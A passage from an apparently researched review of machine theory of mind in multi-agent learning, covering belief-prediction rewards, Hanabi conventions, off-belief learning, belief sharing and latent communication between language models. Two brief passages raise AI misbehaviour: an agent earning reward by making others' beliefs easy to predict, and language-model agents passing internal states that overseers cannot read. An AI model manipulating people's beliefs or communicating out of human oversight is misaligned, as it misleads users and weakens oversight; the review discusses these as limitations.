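Here r_task is the ordinary reward from the game, r_tom is minus the average error in predicting the other agents' beliefs, and λ sets how much r_tom counts. For a yes-or-no belief, the error is the cross-entropy. If A is certain that the door is unlocked and B gives that belief a probability of 0.5, B's r_tom is −0.69. If B gives it a probability of 0.9, r_tom is −0.11.

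Oguntola and colleagues used the prediction error as a reward, rather than only to train the predictor, because an agent chooses actions to gain future reward. It can then learn to go where it can observe the others, to communicate, or to act in ways that make their beliefs more predictable. The agent earns the same reward for finding out what others believe as for leading them to believe something easy to predict. That is harmless in a simulated game, but it would be a serious flaw in an agent that serves people.

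Training requires access to every agent's belief layer, but acting does not, so a trained agent could in principle play alongside people or agents of a different design. Oguntola and colleagues tested their agents in a game of deception with two "good" agents, one adversary and two landmarks, one of which is the target. No agent is told which landmark that is. The good agents get a clue, a weighted sum of their distances to the target, while the adversary can only watch how they move. The good agents earn more when one of them is near the target and the adversary is far from it, so they have to find the target without revealing it to the adversary. The belief layer represents which landmark is the target and the weight given to each agent's distance.

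| What the agents had | Reward, good agents | Reward, adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| First-order beliefs, all agents | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| The same, plus second-order reward for the good agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| The same, plus second-order reward for the adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the second-order reward did better, and its opponents did worse. With the reward, the good agents sometimes swapped landmarks, which they had not done without it, and the adversary moved more decisively.

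These are averages over five training runs in one simple game, and Oguntola and colleagues call them preliminary. They report each configuration at its best settings, and the configurations with the second-order reward had an extra setting to tune, λ. The rewards also do not measure how accurate the second-order beliefs were.

For an agent that serves people, the more important limitation is that the simulator trains these beliefs towards the truth, not towards anyone's opinion. An agent can still be wrong if it lacks information, but its second-order predictions are predictions of another network's best estimate of a fact. People's views are often not estimates of this kind. Two people can see the same evidence and disagree, and a simulator has no true answer to supply for some questions, such as whether a neighbourhood is pleasant.

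The true state of the environment is still a useful training signal for a team. Huang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, train each agent's internal state to predict the parts of the environment it can't see, then remove the predicting component before the agents act. They argue that reward is too sparse to train on alone, and that doing so can erase information about teammates that isn't immediately useful. On four tasks, including simulated football and warehouse work, their agents learned faster and performed better than similar agents without this training.

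### Inferring a partner's intentions to choose a policy

All of this training assumes that the agent can use a good model of its partner. A common way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to train a single policy with many partners, but the policy may learn behaviour that works passably with all of them without adapting to any. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) instead train several specialist policies and use the partner's inferred intentions to choose among them.

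Ni and colleagues first train ten pairs of agents and test them in cross-play, where agents play with partners trained separately. The similarity of two pairs is their total score when they exchange partners, divided by their total score with their own partners. If each pair scores 100 on its own, and the two mixed pairs score 40 and 60, the similarity is 100/200, or 0.5. An algorithm groups similar pairs into clusters, and Ni and colleagues train one specialist policy per cluster to work with the agents in it.

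They also train one network per cluster to predict a partner's intention, and a general network on all the clusters together. An intention is the partner's next high-level action, such as picking up an onion. During training, these intentions come from the recordings. When the agent meets a new partner, it runs all these networks on what it has observed. At each step, it follows the policy of the cluster whose network's predictions have so far most closely matched the general network's.

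Ni and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with simulated partners that the agent had not trained with. The agent matched or beat the single policy in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. Its lead grew when the training pool was larger. Removing either the clusters or the selection step worsened performance.

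However, the agent seems to benefit mostly from recognising what kind of partner it has met, which may matter more than theory of mind. When Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, such as moving left, the average score fell only slightly. Predicting a partner's basic actions therefore seems almost enough to recognise what kind of partner it is. The networks also don't represent beliefs, so they can't distinguish a partner who doesn't want onions from one who doesn't know where the onions are.

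### Training on beliefs instead of facts

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) model beliefs and desires separately, and train the belief part of the model on each agent's actual beliefs. This is possible because the agents are simulated pedestrians whose beliefs the researchers set. Each pedestrian has preferences among 24 places and may wrongly believe that up to five of them are closed.

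The network takes as input ten past walks by a pedestrian, five recent walks and the current walk so far. It infers desires from the past walks, and false beliefs by comparing the past walks with the recent ones. For example, someone who has stopped visiting a café may think it has closed. The network predicts the destination using only the inferred desires, the inferred beliefs and the current walk, so a researcher can change a belief by hand and see how the prediction changes.

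The table gives the percentage of destinations each model predicted correctly for pedestrians with combinations of false beliefs that did not appear in the training data.

| Model | Half the walk seen | Whole walk seen |
|---|---|---|
| Network, current walk only | 25.8 | 42.5 |
| Network, with earlier walks | 26.3 | 41.3 |
| The same, also trained on beliefs and desires | 28.5 | 43.6 |
| Structured network | 34.4 | 51.9 |
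| Handwritten Bayesian model | 34.0 | 94.4 |

The third and fourth models had the same data and training labels, so the gain between them comes from making the prediction depend on explicit beliefs and desires. The Bayesian model performs far better at the end because its designers built in the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route.

But the network was poor at inferring beliefs. It classified 76.1% of them correctly, while always answering "open" would have scored at least 79%, because every pedestrian believed at least 19 of the 24 places were open. Its F1 score, which combines how many false beliefs a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one, was 33.3%, compared with zero for always answering "open". Removing the belief component changed the network's prediction accuracy on the standard tests by less than one percentage point.

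Changing beliefs by hand had little effect either. When Doering and colleagues marked a pedestrian's destination as closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Substituting a different desire shifted 14 to 34 points of probability towards the matching places. This fits Baker and colleagues' earlier suggestion that beliefs are less directly tied to actions than desires are. False beliefs were also rare in the training data, and the network detected more of them when Doering and colleagues made them more common.

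### Teammates inside a world model

A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will unfold, so that an agent can simulate plans before it acts. In a team, the model must also predict what teammates will do. In *MetaMind*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) have each agent learn to do this from its own behaviour. An agent has access to its own goal and beliefs, so it can train a network to infer them from its actions. It checks each inference by testing whether the inferred goal and beliefs would lead it to the same actions. It then applies the network to its teammates' actions, without needing their internal data.

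Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind in small battles from the video game StarCraft. It won more often than the strongest rival method on 9 of 13 maps, mostly by a few percentage points. The difference was much larger when they replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a separate training run and allowed a little more training. MetaMind then won an average of 62.7% of the time over eight maps, compared with 25.9% for the rival, whose agents learn with access to one another's data.

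This is good evidence that the method works with unfamiliar teammates, but weaker evidence that it infers their beliefs. The "beliefs" are internal vectors with no fixed meaning, and the win rates do not measure whether they match anything in the teammate. Like Moreno and colleagues' agents, MetaMind models others as similar to itself. Wang and colleagues prove that it will correctly identify a teammate's goal if the teammate acts enough like it, but people may not meet that condition.

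*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes splitting a world model's internal state into one component for the environment and another for the teammate. The agent could then imagine the same situation with different teammates and prepare for each. The paper describes the design and a plan for testing it, but reports no results. The teammate component would be trained to predict the teammate's next action, as the original ToMnet was, so it would represent the teammate's beliefs only as far as they help with that prediction.

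## How do agents pass beliefs to one another?

An agent usually has to infer a partner's beliefs from behaviour that the partner chose for other reasons. The partner can make this easier by choosing an action because of what it reveals, sending a message, or sharing part of its internal state. All three are forms of belief transfer, in which one agent's belief becomes input to another's. The receiver still has to interpret that input, and can form a false belief even if the sender's belief was true.

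### Hints in Hanabi

Most research on passing beliefs through actions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team must play each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card that fits, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and its score is zero if it loses all three.

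Suppose on the first turn Leo tells Maya that one of her cards is green, and she can see no green cards in his hand. There are ten green cards, and she could play only the three 1s at this point, so the literal content of the hint gives her card a 30% chance of being playable. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call this grounded information. But Maya and Leo may have a convention, an agreed but arbitrary way of signalling that works only if both follow it. If they have agreed to hint a card's colour only when the card is playable, Maya can be certain she holds a green 1. If Leo is unreliable, and gives the hint for 90% of playable green cards and 10% of other green cards, then by Bayes' rule the chance that her card is playable is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%.

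The hint is the same in all three cases. The difference comes from Maya's model of how Leo chooses his hints, which supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Leo can see her card, so he is giving her evidence rather than passing on an uncertain belief. To choose that evidence well, he needs a second-order belief about what she will conclude from it.

Conventions can also give meaning to silence. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that if players signal in certain situations, a partner who sees no signal can infer that they are not in one of those situations. Experienced players justify many of their conventions by reasoning explicitly about one another's beliefs and intentions. They can also build one convention on another. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a player who doesn't play a card after receiving a "playable" hint about it may be signalling that something else is more urgent.

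### Public beliefs and rewards for informative actions

To predict what Maya will conclude, Leo has to consider what she thinks he knows, what she thinks he thinks she knows, and so on. The Bayesian Action Decoder (Foerster and colleagues, 2019) avoids this regress with a public belief about the hidden cards, based only on information available to every player. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agents update this belief by Bayes' rule, using the policy of whichever player has just acted. Because every player can compute the public belief, nobody has to guess what the others think it is.

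The update works only if everyone knows the policy behind each action. Foerster and colleagues therefore trained a "public player", which sees only public information and chooses a rule for the player whose turn it is. They illustrated the problem with a small game in which two players each receive card 1 or card 2 at random, and the second player sees the first player's action. If the rule is "play A with card 1 and B with card 2", and the first player plays A, the public belief that the first player has card 1 rises from 50% to 100%. If the rule is "play A with either card", the same action leaves it at 50%. The public player can therefore choose rules partly for how much the action will reveal.

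Policy Belief Learning, which dates from 2018, instead rewards each agent for informing its partner. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, alternate between two kinds of training. They first train a belief network to predict a player's private information from the public history of the game. They then hold that network fixed and train the policy on the reward

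r = r_e + α r_c

Here r_e is the reward from the game and α sets how much the communication reward r_c counts. If the agent's private information is x, and its partner gives x a probability of b_new after seeing the agent's action, then

r_c = ln(b_new) − ln(b_best)

where b_best is the highest probability the partner had given x up to then. If the partner's probability for the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent earns 0.59. If a confusing action then lowers it to 0.7, the agent loses 0.25, and bringing it back to 0.9 earns nothing. The agent therefore can't collect rewards by repeatedly confusing its partner and correcting the confusion.

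An agent can earn this reward only by moving its partner's belief towards the truth, whereas it could also earn the reward Oguntola and colleagues used by making others' beliefs easy to predict. Calculating this reward requires a true answer to compare the belief with, which a card game provides.

Policy Belief Learning came close to the best possible score in the two-card game, and Tian and colleagues also applied it to bidding in bridge. In their main version, an agent can consult its partner's belief network during training. In another version, it uses its own belief network to estimate what its partner would conclude, which assumes that the partner reasons the same way. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that success then depends on how similar the two networks are. *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (2021) also uses centralised training to address this problem.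 Agents show one another their beliefs during training, and each learns to estimate what its partner believes about its private information.

Fuchs and colleagues tried a similar reward in Hanabi without giving agents access to private information. Each agent estimated its partner's belief by counting the cards that the partner could not rule out. Agents given only this estimate scored no better than ordinary agents, but those also rewarded for hints that brought the partner's estimated belief closer to the truth scored about two points higher than ordinary agents in five-player games. In this experiment at least, a second-order belief improved scores only when the agent had an incentive to change what its partner believed.

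### Why a private convention fails with a stranger

In self-play, agents train and play with copies of themselves, so they can settle on any code that works. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*: one team learns that a green hint also means "play your rightmost card", while another learns the same rule for yellow. Both teams do equally well, but a player from one will misread a player from the other, even though each follows its own team's code correctly.

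Hu and colleagues reduced the problem to a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a lamp on or leave it off without affecting the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. Agents trained by self-play used the lamp as a code, but "on" meant cat in some runs and dog in others. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten separate runs, the agents scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest. Their average score was roughly zero, less than the point Alice could have earned by ending the game.

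Hu and colleagues tested agents trained with an earlier self-play method, the simplified action decoder, in two-player Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 in cross-play. Muglich and colleagues report a cross-play score of 6.26 for agents downloaded from the same source, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but both cross-play scores are very low.

One remedy, Other-Play, trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game's interchangeable labels, such as the colours, shuffled. A code that gives green a special meaning then fails during training, so the agent learns not to use it. The designers must know in advance which labels are interchangeable, and some arbitrary conventions survive because they don't depend on these labels.

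### Off-belief learning: ignoring what the partner may have meant

Off-belief learning avoids arbitrary conventions by controlling how agents interpret one another's past actions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a simple starting policy, usually one that picks every action at random.
2. Train a belief network to predict a player's own hidden cards from what that player has observed, on the assumption that everyone has followed the starting policy.
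3. Train a new policy. At each turn, draw a possible hand from the belief network, simulate the agent's action and its partner's reply, and use the outcome to update the action's value. The partner's reply comes from the new policy, not from the starting one.
4. To add a level of reasoning, make the new policy the starting policy and repeat.

The agent therefore interprets the past as if random players had produced it, but plans for a future in which everyone plays well. In the pet game, a random Alice would switch the lamp on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from the lamp. Guessing is then worth zero on average, so he takes 0.5 instead. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly, and they earn 10 − 5 = 5. Alice can predict both outcomes, so she removes the barrier, and every run reaches this same solution.

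The assumption of randomness covers only the past. This matters because if Alice also expected Bob to act randomly in future, removing the barrier would be worth about −4.8, so she would end the game for 1 instead. Agents that use ordinary level-based reasoning, where each level responds to the one below, do this at level 1.

The new policy is noisily rational with a fixed β. It values each action as if everyone had followed the starting policy until now and would follow the new policy from now on. Hu and colleagues proved that only one policy meets these conditions for a given starting policy and β. Two laboratories that use the same starting policy and β should therefore produce compatible agents, apart from errors in training, even if they have never been in contact.

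The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives scores for games with a bot that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate people who played online.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot imitating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified action decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Ordinary reasoning in levels | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
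| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Even without conventions, level-1 agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. A level-1 Maya would keep her estimate for the green card at 30%, however obvious Leo's meaning might seem to a person. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner tends to share useful facts, so it would attach some meaning to Leo's choice of hint. Most of the improvement with the human-like bot came from this extra level.

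An off-belief agent discards evidence by design. This makes its beliefs less accurate than they could be when it plays with a familiar partner, but it keeps the agent from being badly wrong about a stranger. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people routinely adapt to a partner and establish new conventions during a game, and that their agents do not.

### Learning to read many conventions

Muglich and colleagues took almost the opposite approach, leaving the players free to develop their own conventions and training a belief network to interpret them. The network, a transformer of the kind used in language models, learned from games by six or twelve different policies to predict the hidden cards from a player's history. It predicted the cards in games by a policy outside its training set nearly as well as a network trained on that policy.

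To test whether better beliefs led to better play, they trained an agent to play with six of the policies, giving it the belief network's internal state as an extra input. They then tested it with policies from outside that group. With partners trained by the simplified action decoder, it averaged 12.36, compared with 10.29 for an agent trained the same way without the belief network. With Other-Play partners, the scores were 18.30 and 17.49, which is weaker evidence because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. A belief network trained only on the simplified action decoder's games also helped a little with Other-Play partners, so some of what it had learned applied to a different family of conventions.

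These gains are modest. The self-play agents had averaged 6.26 with one another, so most of the improvement came from training with several partners, and the belief network added about two points. A score of 12 out of 25 is still poor. The agent's play is mediocre despite the network's accurate predictions, probably in part because its partner has not learned to understand the agent's signals, though the agent may understand its partner's.

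Muglich and colleagues infer that the conventions of the simplified action decoder's agents mainly convey what a partner can do with a card. They infer this because the belief network did better on an unseen policy from these agents the more compatible that policy was with one in its training set, and this relationship was clearer when the network predicted whether a card was playable than when it predicted which card it was. If so, an agent could interpret such a signal correctly and still know little about which card it has.

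### Agreeing with one another, but not with people

Later work has nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi with a simple change to training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a much larger bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. After training, the agents always took their policy's most probable action. With the bonus weighted at 0.01, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. At 0.05, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45, slightly better than off-belief learning.

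Forkel and colleagues proved that in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads training to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable labels alike. But the bonus can rule out good policies. In a version of the pet game where showing Bob the pet reduces the reward by 8, showing it and guessing correctly would earn 2. A bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary codes also makes Bob's guesses unreliable during training, so Alice learns to end the game for a reward of 1 instead. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the bonus closed the gap only when it was so large that the agents could barely learn to play.

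High cross-play scores between runs of one method do not show that an agent can understand other partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) showed this by pairing Hanabi agents with two kinds of unfamiliar partner: bots trained on more than 147,000 games between people, and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows written conventions popular with human players.

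They also tested a new kind of agent, a Hanabi-playing program written by a language model such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The model had up to two hours to write the program, test it in self-play and revise it. The program then played without the model's help. In some runs, the model also received the written conventions.

| Agent | Cross-play, same method | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
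|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable's program, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable's program, conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

In the table, the agents that scored best in cross-play within their own method scored worst with both kinds of unfamiliar partner. Reading the conventions raised Fable's score with Will-Hanabi by more than five points but lowered it slightly with the other bots. This makes sense, since a convention helps only when the partner follows it.

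The best agent overall was a hybrid. Chirra and colleagues trained a recurrent network in self-play and penalised it for departing from the actions Astra's program would choose. They suggest that the programs score lower on their own because belief updates that depend on a long history of play are hard to code. In the hybrid, the network handles the history and the program steers it towards conventions that other players use.

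Language models may have learned some of these conventions from their training data. When Chirra and colleagues asked four models to recall them, the models earned 83% to 89% of the available points, but they applied the conventions correctly in only 42% to 75% of worked examples. Such prior knowledge is an advantage over agents that learn from nothing, but people also rely on it with strangers, having encountered other people's habits before. All the partners in this study were bots, and Chirra and colleagues caution against treating the results as evidence that the models coordinate effectively with people.

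In some tasks, avoiding arbitrary conventions leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on. If two strangers must pick the same card out of five without talking, no card stands out as the one to choose. People would look at a card and follow each other's gaze. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a similar signal. Each agent sees a map of where its partner's network was directing its attention one step earlier, and learns to attend to the object its partner will focus on next. Agents trained this way had higher cross-play scores than those trained with alternative methods in the card task, a foraging game and a cooking game. The signal works between strangers because it points to something both can see. But the method needs access to the partner's attention, which for a person would mean tracking their gaze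 or asking them.

### Messages: conclusions or evidence?

Agents with a separate message channel do not have to encode information in their moves. SymmToM (symmetric machine theory of mind) is an environment for studying such agents, in which all of them have the same abilities and interact freely, so each can both speak and listen. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) says that theory of mind improves an agent's chance of success in this environment, and *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (2024) reports that agents which modelled others' mental states did significantly better there. This fits the task, since knowing what others have already heard helps an agent decide what to tell them.

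A sender must also choose between sending its conclusion and sending the evidence behind it. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Its agents, like those of Pitliya and colleagues, use active inference rather than reinforcement learning, but any agents that combine beliefs in this way would face the same problem.

In posterior sharing, an agent sends its posterior, which is its belief after taking everything into account. The receiver treats this as a new observation and multiplies it into its own belief. In likelihood sharing, the agent sends only how strongly its latest observation supports each possibility. The difference matters when the agents already share information. Suppose two agents both start with odds of 3 to 1 that an object is in the kitchen, perhaps because they have read the same note, and neither makes any further observations.

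| | Sharing posteriors | Sharing only new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 to 1 (75%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| After one exchange | 9 to 1 (90%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| After two exchanges | 81 to 1 (98.8%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |

With posterior sharing, each agent treats the other's 3 to 1 odds as independent support, although both come from the same note. On the second exchange, they count the note twice more and become almost certain without having learned anything. With likelihood sharing, neither agent has new evidence to send, so the odds don't change.

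Sharing posteriors can also outweigh evidence that the belief is false. In Çatal and colleagues' simulation, an agent at the object's location sees it only 80% of the time, and an agent elsewhere wrongly reports seeing it 20% of the time. Failing to see the object in the kitchen is therefore four times as likely if it isn't there. If one of the two agents looks there and sees nothing, its odds that the object is in the kitchen fall from 3:1 (75%) to 3:4 (43%), which is what both agents should then believe. But if it exchanges posteriors with the other agent, which is still at 3:1, both end up at 9:4 (69%). After another exchange they reach 84%, which is higher than the 75% they held before one of them looked.

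Çatal and colleagues produced both effects in a simulated search and called them echo chambers and self-doubt. When two agents that could not move started with a slight shared preference for two locations, posterior sharing made them steadily more confident. When four agents started with a strong belief in one wrong location, they all eventually went there and saw nothing, but could not rule it out because the messages they received outweighed what they saw. Neither problem occurred with likelihood sharing from the same starting points.

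In the general search task, however, agents found the object about equally often under the two schemes, and both schemes worked better than not communicating. The harm thus appeared in particular starting conditions, which the researchers had set up to produce it. Agents in such searches typically start with even odds across the locations, and combining even odds by multiplication still gives even odds. Repeated exchanges would still count genuine observations more than once, but this makes agents overconfident in a conclusion that is usually right.

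Likelihood sharing also has weaknesses. It treats each report as independent, so if two agents describe the same sighting, or one repeats what it heard from the other, the double counting returns. It also leaves out what an agent learned before the conversation. If one agent's 3 to 1 came from its own earlier search and not from the shared note, the other agent would benefit from knowing it. In principle, two agents can exchange posteriors safely if each divides out the belief they had in common. In the example, 3 × 3 / 3 gives 3 to 1 again. But to do this they have to know which part of their beliefs they share, which is itself a second-order belief. For the same reason, a team has difficulty detecting an error that all its members share.

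People in a discussion can avoid some of this by giving reasons. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* that most simulations of how opinions spread have agents exchange only their opinions, without reasons. In one long-established model, agents repeatedly average their opinions. Averaging would correctly keep the two agents in the kitchen example at 75%, but it would also keep them there if they had found separate evidence and ought to be surer. In Assaad and colleagues' framework, agents exchange arguments. An argument's strength is the ratio of its probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false, which is the same ratio that an agent uses in likelihood sharing. Someone who hears the same argument twice can also recognise it, but can't tell from two reports of "75%" whether they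 have the same source.

### Passing internal states between language models

Language-model agents usually communicate in ordinary text. One model writes a message, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and another reads it. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveys eighteen methods that skip this step and pass on numbers from inside the sending model. The methods transfer three main kinds of internal state:

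- Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input. They carry the least information about what the model has computed.
- Hidden states are the outputs of a model's intermediate layers. They reflect the context in which a token appears.
- Key-value caches hold what every attention layer has stored about each token so far. A receiver that gets the sender's cache can continue almost as if it had read the same text itself.

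The main attraction of sending internal representations instead of text is that text leaves information out. One token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state has room for more than 40,000. A hidden state may reflect the alternatives the model was considering and how probable it thought each one was, much of which is lost when the model outputs a single word. One method, CIPHER, sends an average of all the possible next tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. This transfers a probability distribution over what to write next, which is not the same as a belief about the world.

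A new channel may improve the performance of a team of models even if the receiver uses none of the information it can carry. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether the receiver uses this information by replacing the sender's cache with one from a different question, one full of zeros, or random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache. If the receiver relies on what the sender computed about the current question, a cache from another question should be much less useful.

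They mainly studied LatentMAS, a system that passes whole caches between copies of one model. In one set of tests, only the sender read the four invented facts linking nonsense words, and the receiver had to say which of four words went with another. With the right cache, the open model Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a sender that had read irrelevant facts, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it received the cache for a different question, about 64% of its answers were correct for that other question, so it was clearly using the sender's information even when that information was misleading.

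The other tests used standard benchmark questions in mathematics, science and medicine, which the receiver could have solved alone. Whether the cache came from the right question made almost no difference. For the Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues established that any effect was smaller than 2.8 percentage points, the average gain over communicating in text reported in the LatentMAS paper. On one medical benchmark, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache lowered it by 0.4. Most of the benefit there came from receiving a well-formed cache, whichever question it came from.

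Systems can also fail to transfer information that the receiver needs. Cheng and colleagues tested two other systems on questions that only the sender could answer. KVComm, which passes on selected layers of the cache, transferred part of the information. C2C, which translates one model's cache for a different model, showed no detectable transfer of information about the particular question. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that one model has passed information to another.

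The successful tests show that a cache can transfer facts that the receiver then uses in its answers. In that limited sense, a cache can transfer a belief. But the sender had read the facts and had no reason to doubt them, so the tests don't show that a cache can transfer a degree of belief. To show that, an experimenter would have to give the sender evidence that leaves it, say, 75% sure of something, and then check that the receiver is about as sure of the same thing. Posterior sharing transfers degrees of belief by design, because agents send each other their probabilities.

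Internal states are also much harder to check than messages. Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee what agents tell one another, since anyone can read it. This matters most when the belief is about a person. A user who reads "the user wants the cheapest flight" can object that she wants the earliest one, which she couldn't do if the agents had passed the belief on as a cache.

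## Do trained agents really track what others believe?

An agent can cooperate well without representing its partner's beliefs. Suppose the rear robot in the warehouse has learned to slow down whenever the front robot pauses. If the front robot pauses only when it is unsure which doorway is open, this rule produces the same behaviour as reasoning about the front robot's uncertainty, and the team earns the same reward. The difference shows only when the front robot pauses for another reason, such as a low battery.

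Aru, Labash and colleagues argued in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that such shortcuts can explain many of deep learning's apparent successes at theory of mind, because the tasks were too narrow. In a narrow task, a cue such as the pause nearly always accompanies the belief, so the network can earn full reward by learning only the cue. Even the Machine Theory of Mind network may have succeeded with false beliefs by learning that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next move.

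### What each kind of test can show

Researchers have several ways to look for beliefs in a trained agent, and each leaves room for a different shortcut.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Changes the facts without the other agent noticing, then checks what the observer predicts | A rule that fits only this scenario, such as "agents go back to where things were" |
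| Perspective-taking | Varies what the other agent can see | A geometric rule about lines of sight |
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict a belief from the network's activations | Information that is present but that the policy ignores |
| Intervention | Alters the internal representation and checks whether behaviour changes to match | A representation that works only in this task |
| New partners | Pairs the agent with partners trained separately | Habits that the partners happen to share |

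*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) shows how little a perspective-taking task may require. Its experiment was modelled on studies of chimpanzees in which a subordinate animal got more food when a dominant one could not see some of it. In the simulation, a subordinate agent moves around a grid that contains one piece of food and a stationary dominant agent. The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant can't see it and loses 1,000 if the dominant can. The dominant sees everything in the half of the grid it faces, so the subordinate has to combine the dominant's position and orientation with the position of the food. There are more than 20,000 starting arrangements.

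Agents learned to pass simple tests of this kind, but they only needed a rule like "eat only if the food is behind the dominant". The dominant never acts on what it sees, so the subordinate gains nothing by attributing a mental state to it. The task also concerns what the dominant can see now, which is not the same as what it believes. To test for beliefs, an experimenter could let the dominant see the food, move the food while the dominant isn't looking, and check whether the subordinate expects the dominant to go to the old place. Labash and colleagues claimed only to have tested some simple aspects of perspective taking, and three of them later co-wrote the critique in *Mind the Gap*.

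A more direct test is a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict what an agent should believe from its activations. If the probe succeeds, even in games it was not trained on, then the network holds that information in an accessible form, although the policy may not use it. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing, since the network may store it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

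An intervention can show whether a network uses the information it contains about beliefs. Cheng and colleagues intervened by swapping caches between language models. Doering and colleagues marked a pedestrian's destination as closed in their network's belief component, and the predicted probability of that destination fell by about two percentage points, so the network did use the belief, but only a little. This intervention was easy because they had built a component for beliefs, whereas in an ordinary network a researcher must first find where the belief is, if there is one.

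### A game that rewards stopping early

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling, 2025) turns the cooperative card game Yōkai into a setting where researchers can run several of these tests on the same agents. In the simplest version, two players have nine face-down cards, three of each colour, laid out in a square. They win if all the cards of each colour end up next to one another. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards and moves one card. The player then either turns a hint card face up or places a face-up hint on one of the nine cards, after which nobody can move or look at that card. Three of the four hints are ambiguous because they show two colours, and the rules allow misleading hints. Players can see which cards their partner looks at, but not the colours of those cards.

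The game lasts eight turns, but a player can end it at the start of any turn. If the cards are correctly grouped, the score is

5 × hints still face down + 2 × hints face up but not placed + correct hints − wrong hints

A pair that plays all eight turns can therefore score at most 4. If they stop after six turns, with one hint face down and three placed correctly, they score 5 + 3 = 8. If they stop when the cards are not correctly grouped, they lose.

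After six turns, the player deciding whether to stop has looked at no more than six of the nine cards. Unless those cards determine the colours of the rest, the player has to infer them from hints and the partner's moves. Suppose Maya remembers that card 1 is blue. Leo looks at cards 1 and 2, then moves card 1 next to card 2. If Leo is trying to group cards by colour, both must be blue, so Maya learns the colour of card 2 without having looked at it. If she then puts a third blue card beside them, Leo can infer that she understood his move, and neither needs to use another turn to check.

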